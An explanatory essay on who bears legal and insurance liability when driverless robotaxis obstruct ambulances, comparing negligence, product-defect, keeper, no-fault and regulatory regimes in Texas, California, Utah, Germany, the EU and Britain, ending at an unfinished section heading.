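These rules apply to drivers, and states differ on who drives a car with nobody in it. In California, if the driver's seat is empty, the operator is the person who causes the technology to engage, which in practice means the company. Texas used to treat the owner of the driving system as the operator, but only when deciding whether the car had obeyed traffic law. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which took effect in September 2025, the driving system "is the operator of the vehicle". Traffic tickets go to the car's owner or the company the state has authorised to run it.

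Treating the software as the operator is odd for a bereaved family, because software has no money and cannot be sued. The statute's section on operators does not specify who pays damages. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *SB 2807 LE Handout*, written for police, describes the operator as whoever causes the system to engage, which is closer to California's rule than to the Texas statute. Another 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed treating the system's manufacturer as the operator for liability, but only after a collision, so it would not have covered a blocked ambulance. A judge would probably hold the company responsible for the system's violations, since otherwise nobody would be. Waymo could reply that the legislature had the chance to write that rule and did not.

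Two other Texas provisions are poorly suited to the Guadalupe Street cars. Texas makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a police officer's directions, but a car's failure to recognise a hand signal is not wilful. The 2025 act requires each vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which it defines as a stable stop that reduces "the risk of a collision". A car that stops safely in front of an ambulance meets that definition. Compliance with such a minimum is useful evidence for a company, but it does not usually defeat a negligence claim.

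### Judging the software as a careful human

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, suggest in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that legislatures could get round these difficulties by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver behaved negligently and caused a loss, the injured person could sue the manufacturer of the driving system for negligence. The manufacturer would keep the usual defences, including the argument that the injured person was partly at fault.

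The standard is what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in similar circumstances. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) sets it out in a model statute. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver rather than an average one. Average driving includes that of people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

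This would make obstruction cases much simpler. The family in Austin would only have to show that an attentive human would have driven on when officers waved. They would not need to establish whether the cars misread the gesture, waited too long for a remote agent or lost their connection. The rest of the fleet's safety record would not matter either. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

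The comparison with a human driver is harder when a car stops because something has failed. A car that stops because it has lost its connection is more fairly compared to a driver who stops in a lane and refuses to move until someone answers the phone. A manufacturer might instead compare it to a driver whose engine dies in the road, who is not negligent. Koopman and Widen argue that companies assessing the risk of a stop should count the harm that may follow it, including disruption to emergency services. Where one company makes the system and another runs the fleet, the manufacturer would pay for delays caused by the operator's thin staffing, unless their contract shifted the cost to the operator.

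The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* objects to a Missouri liability bill as premature because ordinary tort law is probably adequate. That may be true of negligence claims against a company like Waymo, which both makes the system and runs the fleet. The argument is less convincing in Texas, where the legislature has already changed the ordinary rules by naming the software as the operator.

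### Is a car that stops a defective product?

The family could also claim that the driving system's design is defective. Most American courts decide such claims with a risk-utility test, in which they consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In Texas, the family must prove that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented or significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. California law is more favorable to claimants because, once the family has shown that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

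Here the alternative would be a system that clears the road. It might pull over to the kerb before asking for remote help, or follow an officer's gestures even when they contradict the traffic light. But a car that moves when it is unsure can also hurt people. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over out of traffic (Legal Reader, *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*, 2026). A company would tell a jury about this case.

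The family has a better chance of winning if the alternative rule it proposes is narrow. Requiring every uncertain car to leave the lane would probably cause some collisions, whereas requiring a car to creep forward when an officer is waving and its sensors show clear road ahead would cause very few. Waymo's announcement after the San Francisco blackout that it would update its software suggests that better rules were feasible. Courts generally do not let a family use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may admit evidence of it if the company denies that the improvement was possible.

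Another obstacle is that product liability developed for goods that companies sell, whereas a robotaxi company keeps its cars and sells rides. In 1978 the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to a tyre that its manufacturer had supplied only for testing, because the tyre had never entered the market. Waymo could argue that its driving system has never entered the market either, though it uses the system to carry paying passengers every day.

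Utah has gone furthest in settling these questions by statute, largely in the companies' favour. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), a bill with an effective date of 6 May 2026, bars negligence suits against the manufacturer or developer of a driverless system over harm that arises while the system is driving. To win a design claim, a family must prove both that a feasible alternative existed and that the system, across all its use, injures more people than human drivers would. Waymo's crash record would defeat almost any such claim against it. The bill thus gives legal force to the argument that lives saved offset lives lost.

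In return for limits on liability that expire in July 2030, Utah lets an injured person claim up to $100,000 from the self-driving car's owner, or from the company that dispatched it, without proving carelessness or a defect. The vehicle must have "directly caused" the injury, and a company would argue that a car blocking an ambulance did not. The provision covers "injury or property damage" but does not mention death, although the neighbouring provision on manufacturers does. A bereaved family might therefore get nothing.

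### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict against the maker of a driving system concerns a car that did not brake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

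In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Of about $129 million in compensation, Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, and that Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

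Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have urged the court not to create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). A ruling on that point could affect robotaxi cases, because a family would often be arguing that the company should have had a better way of clearing the road than any company yet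 offers.

The verdict shows that a jury will hold a company responsible for a danger its system failed to stop, even when a human created the danger. The verdict is a less useful precedent on causation, because McGee's car hit both victims.

The division of responsibility would matter even more in Austin. Texas jurors assign a percentage of the blame to everyone who contributed to a death, including criminals, and a defendant pays only its own share unless that share is over half. Jurors would surely put most of the blame on the gunman. If the family's loss were $5 million and the jury assigned 10 per cent to Waymo, the company would owe $500,000, and the family could claim the rest only from the gunman's estate. A heart patient's family would recover much more, because jurors can't assign blame to a heart attack.

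### Germany: the keeper pays

Under German law, a victim's family would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a motor vehicle to pay if the vehicle kills or injures someone, or damages property, "in the operation" of the vehicle. The keeper is whoever controls the vehicle's use and bears its costs, which for a robotaxi is normally the operator. The only general excuse is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that reasonable care could not have prevented. A software fault would not qualify, and a power cut probably would not either, because it is foreseeable.

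German courts have long applied this rule to vehicles that are standing still. In 1959 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, held that a vehicle remains in operation while its driver leaves it in traffic and the danger from it continues. In 2014 the court applied section 7 to a car that caught fire in an underground garage because of an electrical fault, more than a day after its owner parked it. The rule applies much more clearly to a robotaxi standing in a traffic lane.

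The keeper is liable even if the vehicle touched no one, as long as it contributed to the harm through the way it moved or by influencing traffic in some other way. Its mere presence is not enough. A car that holds up an ambulance clearly influences traffic.

Section 7 less clearly protects people against this kind of harm. The death must result from the dangers that motor vehicles typically create. In 1991 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a farmer's claim over pigs that had panicked at the noise of a road accident, because the main danger came from the way he kept them. In a 1972 case, it held that a person who caused a crash did not have to pay for damage done by impatient drivers who went round it over the pavement and cycle path, because those drivers had made their own choice. An ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi has made no such choice. German traffic rules also require everyone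 to clear the way at once for an ambulance with its siren on, so delaying one looks like a typical danger of road traffic. The question seems open, but the family has the better argument.

Germany's 2021 rules for driverless vehicles define the minimal risk condition more broadly than Texas does, as a stop in the safest possible place that gives passengers, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. A patient waiting for an ambulance is arguably a third party. The keeper must appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. When the vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe. A supervisor who left a caller on hold for 53 minutes would clearly breach this duty and could be personally liable for carelessness.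 The keeper would still be liable under section 7.

The gunman's guilt would not reduce what a German family could claim from the keeper. Both would be liable for the whole loss, and the keeper could try to recover money from the gunman's estate. But the damages would be smaller than in Texas. German courts award dependants their lost financial support and close relatives a payment for grief, often about €10,000. The 2021 rules cap what the keeper of a driverless vehicle owes for deaths and injuries in one event at €10 million, twice the limit for ordinary vehicles.

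### The European Union: the manufacturer pays for a defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives families a separate claim against the manufacturer for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars in use before that date remain under the 1985 directive. "Put into service" includes products that a company uses commercially without ever selling them, including robotaxis, so Waymo could not rely on the argument about the Texas test tyre.

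The manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defect causes a death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts as a sign of a defect, which would help the family of a patient whose heart monitor did not sound an alarm.

Several rules would help after an obstruction:

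- Software counts as a product, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from updates, or from missing updates, while these are under its control.
- A digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as part of it. Remote assistance may qualify, in which case slow answers could make the car itself defective, though a company could object that advice from a person is not a digital service.
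- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, but only if the claimant shows that they are likely.

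The last rule would help a family show that a software fault made the car stop. It would do little to help them show that the stop killed the patient, because an 11 per cent chance is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The manufacturer can also rebut any of the presumptions, but it cannot reduce its payment because a third party, such as a gunman, contributed to the death.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If a country misses the deadline, families there cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

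The directive does not cover an operator that merely buys its cars, however careless it is. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Once a claimant had proved a breach of a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused an AI system's output or its "failure" to produce one. A car's failure to respond to a hand signal would fit the second case well. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have given only limited help to families like the one in Austin, because they would still have had to prove that the car's failure led to the death.

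For the imagined death in Austin, the rules compare as follows:

| Law | Who would pay | What the family must prove besides causation | Does the gunman's guilt reduce the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in Texas | Waymo as operator | Lack of reasonable care | Yes, unless Waymo is over half responsible |
| Design defect in Texas | Waymo as manufacturer, if the system counts as a product on the market | A safer and feasible design | Yes, unless Waymo is over half responsible |
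| Widen and Koopman's proposal | Waymo as manufacturer | That a careful human would have moved | Yes, under the state's usual rules |
| Utah's no-fault claim | Owner or dispatcher, up to $100,000 | That the system was driving, and that the claim covers deaths | Possibly |
| German keeper liability | Waymo as keeper, up to €10 million | That the death arose from the vehicle's operation | No |
| EU directive | Waymo as manufacturer | A defect, with the help of presumptions | No |

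### The lawsuits so far

There seems to be no reported lawsuit anywhere over a death that followed an autonomous vehicle delaying an ambulance. A family may have sued without publicity or settled privately, but the suits in the news concern collisions. In June 2026, for example, ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) reported on a woman who died when a Tesla crashed into her home.

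Even the lawsuits that involve emergency vehicles are about crashes. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour on a Californian motorway in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The fire engine was parked across the lanes while its crew dealt with an earlier accident. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the terms are confidential and the settlement avoided a jury trial. The case therefore produced no ruling on how a driving system should behave around emergency crews.

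Families may not know that they have a claim, because relatives waiting at a hospital do not see what delayed the ambulance, and nobody has to tell them that a robotaxi was in the way. California and Texas normally allow two years for a wrongful death suit, so a claim against Cruise over Sammy Davis, who died in August 2023, would now almost certainly be too late. If the patient near Natoma Street died on the night of the blackout, the family has until December 2027.

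## Would insurance pay when there was no collision?

If a family won a lawsuit over a blocked ambulance, the operator's insurer would normally pay the damages. Robotaxi companies buy this cover from ordinary insurers. Waymo, for example, has chosen the German insurer Allianz as its partner in Europe, according to *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (Herger, 2026).

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes to someone else, up to a limit, and usually the cost of defending the claim. The 74-year-old heart patient's family would lose its case because there is only an 11 per cent chance that the delay killed her. The operator would owe nothing, and the insurer would pay only for the legal defence.

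Insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay. A harm that hardly ever leads to a successful claim adds almost nothing to the premium, so an operator saves almost nothing on insurance by preventing it.

### "Accident", "use" and "bodily injury"

An operator's insurance may not pay even if the operator loses in court. The standard American policy for business vehicles covers damages for bodily injury caused by an "accident" and resulting from the "ownership, maintenance or use" of the vehicle. Large operators probably negotiate their own terms, which they do not publish, but the standard wording is a reasonable starting point.

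In California, an accident is an unexpected event, and a deliberate act counts as one only if something further and unforeseen happens. A driver who speeds on purpose and then hits another car by mistake has had an accident. A robotaxi's stop is similarly deliberate, because the system is designed to stand still when unsure, and the operator would argue that the ambulance was the unforeseen event. Texas courts ask whether the policyholder intended or expected the injury, and an operator can pass that test more easily.

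An insurer might reply that operators have expected blocked ambulances at least since NHTSA's letter of July 2026. California law forbids insurers to cover a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act. In 2022 a state appeal court applied this rule to ConAgra, one of the three companies liable for lead paint in older homes. It held that ConAgra's insurers did not have to pay, because the business ConAgra had taken over had promoted the paint despite knowing the danger. Insurers can still cover carelessness, so the rule would probably matter only if an operator knew of a specific fault and chose not to fix it.

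"Use" may be harder to satisfy. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man hunting rabbits from his moving car hit a bump, and his pistol, whose trigger he had filed down, went off and wounded a passenger. The California Supreme Court held that his car insurance covered the injury because the injury needed only a slight connection with the use of the car. An operator in California would probably meet this test.

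The Texas Supreme Court is stricter. In *Mid-Century Insurance v. Lindsey* (1999) it held that a vehicle must itself produce the injury and not "merely contribute to cause the condition which produces the injury". It still found coverage for a man wounded by a shotgun that went off when a child climbed into the parked truck holding it. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance fits the excluded description quite well. The court's test is close to Hall's distinction between an event that produces a death and one on which the death merely depends, and in Austin that distinction could decide who pays.

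An operator that lost this argument could turn to its general liability policy. Such policies exclude injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the insurer would have difficulty relying on that exclusion if a court had already found that the injury did not arise that way. Coverage would matter little to the family if the operator could pay without insurance, as a subsidiary of Alphabet can, but a small company might not be able to.

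Standard policies define bodily injury to include sickness and death, so a patient's death counts as bodily injury. If a patient survives and claims only for an added risk, that risk probably does not count.

Exclusions could remove cover even where all three terms fit. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from general liability policies. A driving system is not an obvious example, but a clause that excluded all AI would leave an operator with little useful cover. Cyber exclusions are a more realistic threat. Model clauses in the London property market distinguish a malicious attack from a "cyber incident", which includes a computer system becoming unavailable. A liability policy that excluded such incidents might not cover a fleet that stopped because it had lost its connection, as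 Apollo Go's cars reportedly did in Wuhan.

California limits this risk by requiring manufacturers that test or deploy autonomous vehicles there to prove that they can pay $5 million in judgments for death, injury or property damage, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Ordinary Californian drivers need cover of only $30,000 for one person's injury or death. But the $5 million is for the whole company, however many cars it runs, and it pays only for judgments, so it doesn't help a family that cannot get one. Texas requires only the same minimum cover for autonomous vehicles as for other cars.

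### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain has gone further by making the insurer directly liable to the victim. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies when an automated vehicle causes an accident in a public place while "driving itself". The insurer must pay for any resulting death, injury or damage to other people's property, and the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, according to the transport minister (Hendy, 2025).

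Suppose a robotaxi in London waits at a dark traffic signal for a remote agent's answer and holds up an ambulance. The car is probably still "driving itself", even though it is not moving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* defines this as being in a mode where nobody is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it. An agent who only advises the car does not control it, but if the agent steers it remotely, the rule might stop applying.

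The main difficulty is the word "accident", which the Act does not define. The Act covers two or more causally linked accidents, and the vehicle need only be part of the cause. British judges have long used Lord Macnaghten's phrase from a 1903 case about an injured worker, "an unlooked-for mishap or an untoward event which is not expected or designed". A blocked ambulance is untoward, but most people would not call it an accident if a patient with heart disease died in a queue of traffic, and the insurer would point out that the car did what its designers intended. If a driver swerved round the stopped car and hit someone, the Act would clearly apply.

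The family could also sue the operator for negligence, because the Act leaves everyone else's liability unchanged. The operator's compulsory motor insurance would probably cover the award. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires cover for death or injury "caused by, or arising out of, the use of the vehicle" on a road, a phrase that does not mention an accident. English judges have interpreted this wording broadly. In *Dunthorne v Bentley* (1996), a woman who had run out of petrol parked and ran across the road to get help. The Court of Appeal held that the crash she caused arose out of the use of her car.

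If "accident" were read narrowly, the family would have to prove carelessness, but the operator would probably still be insured. Under either reading, the family must prove that the delay caused the death, because the 2018 Act does not relax that rule. After *Gregg v Scott*, a family with an 11 per cent chance would lose either way.

The insurer-pays rule currently applies to few or no vehicles, because it covers only those on an official list. The list was empty in May 2026, according to *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, a government page. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but each car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. At that time, no company had completed the first stage of the driverless permit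 process in London.

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to replace the list with a fuller system of authorisation, but most of the Act is not yet in force. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, but the section on civil sanctions did not take effect with the rest (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that limits on marketing a car as "self-driving" will follow in January 2027. The government expects the whole Act to be in force in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

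One of the missing parts, which matters for obstructions, will give a licensed operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in the driver's seat. Until then, permit holders and their partners have that job. The 2018 rule on insurers will stay in force and will still use the word "accident". Whether insurance would pay when there was no collision may soon matter in practice, since the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services".

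### The European Union: a stationary car is in use

Under EU law, it is largely settled that a vehicle doesn't have to be moving for its insurance to apply. Member states must ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the "use" of vehicles. In 2014, in a case about a reversing tractor that knocked Damijan Vnuk off a ladder in a Slovenian farmyard, the EU's Court of Justice held that "use" means any use consistent with a vehicle's normal function.

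In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a stationary tractor powering a pump to spray vines was not in use, because it was working as a machine and not as transport. In 2019 it held that a car that caught fire after more than a day parked in a garage was in use, since parking is a normal part of travelling by car. Directive 2021/2118, which has applied since December 2023, wrote this approach into law, covering vehicles whether "stationary or in motion". Britain removed the Vnuk ruling from its law in 2022.

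A robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane is clearly in use by this test. But the directive governs only whether a liability must be insured, and whether the liability exists depends on national law. In Germany the family would still have to show that delaying an ambulance is one of the dangers for which a vehicle's keeper is liable. If they succeeded, they could claim directly from the insurer.

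France is more generous to crash victims. Under a 1985 statute, the insurer of any vehicle "involved" in a traffic accident must compensate injured pedestrians and passengers, and a vehicle can be involved without fault or contact. A heart attack is not a traffic accident, so the statute would not help a heart attack patient whose ambulance was blocked by a stopped car. Someone like Sammy Davis, whom a bus had hit, was in a traffic accident, but it is doubtful that a car that later stopped in front of the ambulance was involved in it. He would hardly need to argue that it was, because the bus's insurer would have to pay for the whole loss.

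### What the claims studies measure

Insurance records also provide some of the best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe. In the first of two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo (2023) described, researchers counted the liability claims that other people made against Waymo. They compared the rate per mile with claims against private cars insured in the same postal areas of San Francisco and greater Phoenix. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the rates for property damage as 0.78 claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. The second study used the same approach over a longer distance:

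| | 3.8 million miles (2023) | 25.3 million miles (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims, Waymo | 3 | 9 |
| Property damage claims expected from human drivers | about 12 | 78 |
| Bodily injury claims, Waymo | 0 | 2 |
| Bodily injury claims expected from human drivers | about 4 | 26 |

In the second study, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, when the researchers also compared the cars with recent models with modern safety equipment. Claims have an advantage over crash counts because they partly reflect who was responsible, and many crashes involving a Waymo happen when someone else hits it.

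The same feature is a weakness in obstruction cases. Few deaths after a delay would lead to a claim, because families seldom learn that a robotaxi was in the way.

The middle estimate of 0.35 obstruction deaths a year over 200 million miles implies about 0.04 deaths over the second study's 25.3 million miles, so the study would have found no claims for such deaths even if every family had filed one. The high estimate of 26 deaths a year implies about three, more than all the injury claims Waymo received. The absence of claims for obstruction deaths is very weak evidence against the high estimate, because so few of these deaths would lead to claims. The figures for human drivers also miss most deaths of this kind, because people who block ambulances with their cars seldom face claims either.

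Insurers want more than crash counts before they charge less for automated miles. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, is asking for data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) adds that American companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage.

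### Cover that does not depend on fault

Some kinds of insurance pay regardless of who was to blame. The simplest is first-party insurance, which people buy to protect themselves. Life insurance would normally pay the heart patient's family no matter what had delayed her ambulance. But she would have paid the premiums, and the operator would contribute nothing.

About a dozen American states have no-fault motor insurance, which pays the medical costs of people injured in traffic regardless of who was careless. Michigan's version comes closest to covering obstruction by a stationary vehicle. It normally excludes parked vehicles, but makes an exception where someone parked in a way that created an unreasonable risk of the injury that occurred. The Michigan Supreme Court also requires more than showing that the injury would not have happened but for the vehicle. No-fault insurance would therefore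 spare the family from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove a close enough connection between the vehicle and the injury, which may be the harder part of their case.

New Zealand has replaced most lawsuits over accidental injury with a public scheme. The scheme covers harm from a health professional's failure to treat someone in time, but generally not illness, so it probably wouldn't cover a heart patient delayed by a car.

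Compensation funds can go further, because legislators can decide how much proof to require. The American vaccine injury programme, which began in 1988, is funded by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The family of someone who dies receives $250,000. People whose injuries are not in the table must prove causation to the ordinary standard.

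Vaccine tables work best for injuries that are otherwise rare. A similar table for delayed ambulances would suit severe allergic reactions, since patients nearly always survive them with prompt treatment, but it would work poorly for heart attacks. In the running example, a fund that paid $250,000 to each of the 28 bereaved families would spend $7 million, though 25 of the families would have lost their relative even without the delay.

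Compensation schemes for workers exposed to radiation face nearly the same problem as the ambulance cases, because nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused. The American scheme for nuclear weapons workers pays if the top of the 99 per cent uncertainty range for the probability that radiation caused the cancer, rather than the best estimate, reaches 50 per cent. A British scheme for nuclear workers pays a quarter of the full award when the probability is 20 to 30 per cent, half at 30 to 40, three-quarters at 40 to 50, and the full award above that.

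Neither scheme would help the heart patients. The best estimate for them is about 11 per cent, and the upper end of the 95 per cent range is only about 21 per cent. The British scale would give half an award to the families of people injured in road crashes, if the 32 per cent figure for a five-minute delay is right. It would also pay in full for the cardiac arrest patient with unusually good prospects, whose probability was 55 per cent. The British scheme has run since 1982, so paying for a probability is workable when there is one well-defined group of claimants and employers have records of each person's dose. For ambulances, the length of the delay is the equivalent of the dose, and the operators have records of it.

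### What insurers could price

Actuaries estimate the claims of a new kind of policyholder by combining its own record with a benchmark:

expected rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × benchmark rate

Z is the credibility of the policyholder's own record, and it rises from 0 towards 1 as the record gets longer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this kind of reasoning to Waymo's crashes, which have both a long record and a human benchmark. Insurers have neither for obstructions, because operators keep their stoppage records confidential and nobody measures how often human drivers block ambulances.

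If regulators published each obstruction's time, place and length, insurers could at least compare operators and work out which delays are most important to prevent. If a cardiac arrest patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival and loses 7 per cent of the remaining chance each minute, clearing a blocking car after two minutes instead of ten saves 3.8 percentage points of survival, while clearing it after 32 minutes instead of 40 saves only 0.4. An insurer that bore the cost of these deaths would therefore reward an operator that answered every call within two minutes more than one that only avoided the longest waits.

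Insurance would also have to allow for many cars stopping at once. A power cut might stop enough cars to delay dozens of ambulances, and the insurer's payout could depend on whether the policy treats the delays as one accident, with a single limit for all the victims, or as separate accidents.

Better data would not raise premiums much unless the law changes. Under the middle assumptions, and valuing a death at $1 million in damages, a single obstruction causes about $690 in expected harm, but the insurer would expect to pay only a small fraction of that. One way around this is parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measurable event occurs. Some Caribbean governments have cover that pays out when a storm is strong enough, without an assessment of each damaged building. A robotaxi policy could pay into a fund for patients whenever a car blocked an emergency vehicle for more than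 two minutes. The insurer could price it from stoppage records alone, but an operator that owes nothing for most obstructions has little reason to buy it unless a regulator requires it.

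## Can fines and permit rules do what lawsuits cannot?

A regulator can punish the obstruction itself, much as police ticket a speeding driver who has hit nobody. The state has to show only that the car was in the way and for how long, which the car's log records. It doesn't have to find out who was in the ambulance, whether they died or what killed them. If an operator carelessly held up 100 heart patients in California, it could receive 100 fines, even though none of the 28 bereaved families could prove its case.

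A state can also set conditions for running a fleet and enforce them before anybody is hurt. How well either method works depends on the size of the fine, how long an obstruction must last to trigger it, and whether anyone enforces it.

### California's emergency contact rules

California has the most detailed rules of this kind in the United States. Under AB 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, a company running driverless cars must keep a free telephone line for emergency officials. Someone who knows where the cars are must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car, let responders move it or make it move as they direct. Each car also needs a two-way voice link with the same 30-second limit. Officials can send a geofencing message naming an area that the cars must leave or avoid, and the company must pass it to its fleet within two minutes.

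These rules address what went wrong in San Francisco and Austin. During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, a city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo, more than 100 times the new limit. In Austin, a geofencing message might have kept the line of Waymos away from Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, but a dispatcher would have had to find time to send it in the first minutes after a mass shooting.

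AB 1777 is weaker on punishment. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024) explains that San Francisco's police had not known whether they could cite a driverless car for a moving violation, or whom to cite. The draft of April 2024 would have let them cite the manufacturer, which would have had 60 days after a conviction to fix the fault. The final law replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, describes the notice as a traffic citation, but it carries no fine, though it can lead the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act against the company.

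The sanction for ignoring the emergency line is also limited. The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies. But as the committee pointed out in 2024, permits to deploy driverless cars do not expire, so the rule matters only to a company that wants to expand.

### Restricting the permit

Until this year the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it hard to respond proportionately to less serious failures. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV took no action on the company's permit, and Cruise voluntarily halved its San Francisco fleet. Regulations that the DMV issued on 28 April 2026 now let it reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or require a person in the car, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Companies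 must also report when their vehicles become immobilised.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo stressed that there had been no injuries or collision near the construction site. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

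The ban followed a repair that had not worked well enough. In June, Waymo recalled its software to improve how its cars recognise freeway construction zones, and a recall report filed with NHTSA shows that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Less than five months later, the DMV cited recurring incursions into these zones. Unlike a lawsuit, the ban did not have to wait for an injury.

The DMV does not appear to have restricted a fleet for blocking ambulances under the new rules, but the same power would allow it to. A restriction would cost an operator far more than a fine. Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to AI Directory. If the average fare is $20, losing a tenth of those rides for one week would cost $1 million in revenue, as much as a hundred fines of $10,000.

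Restricting a fleet would send some of its trips back to human drivers, who crash more often. If human drivers took over all the miles of a tenth of Waymo's fleet for a year, the company's figures imply about four more crashes that cause a serious injury or death. Restrictions should therefore be narrow, such as a limit on how many cars may stay on the road during a power cut.

### How a $10,000 fine shrank

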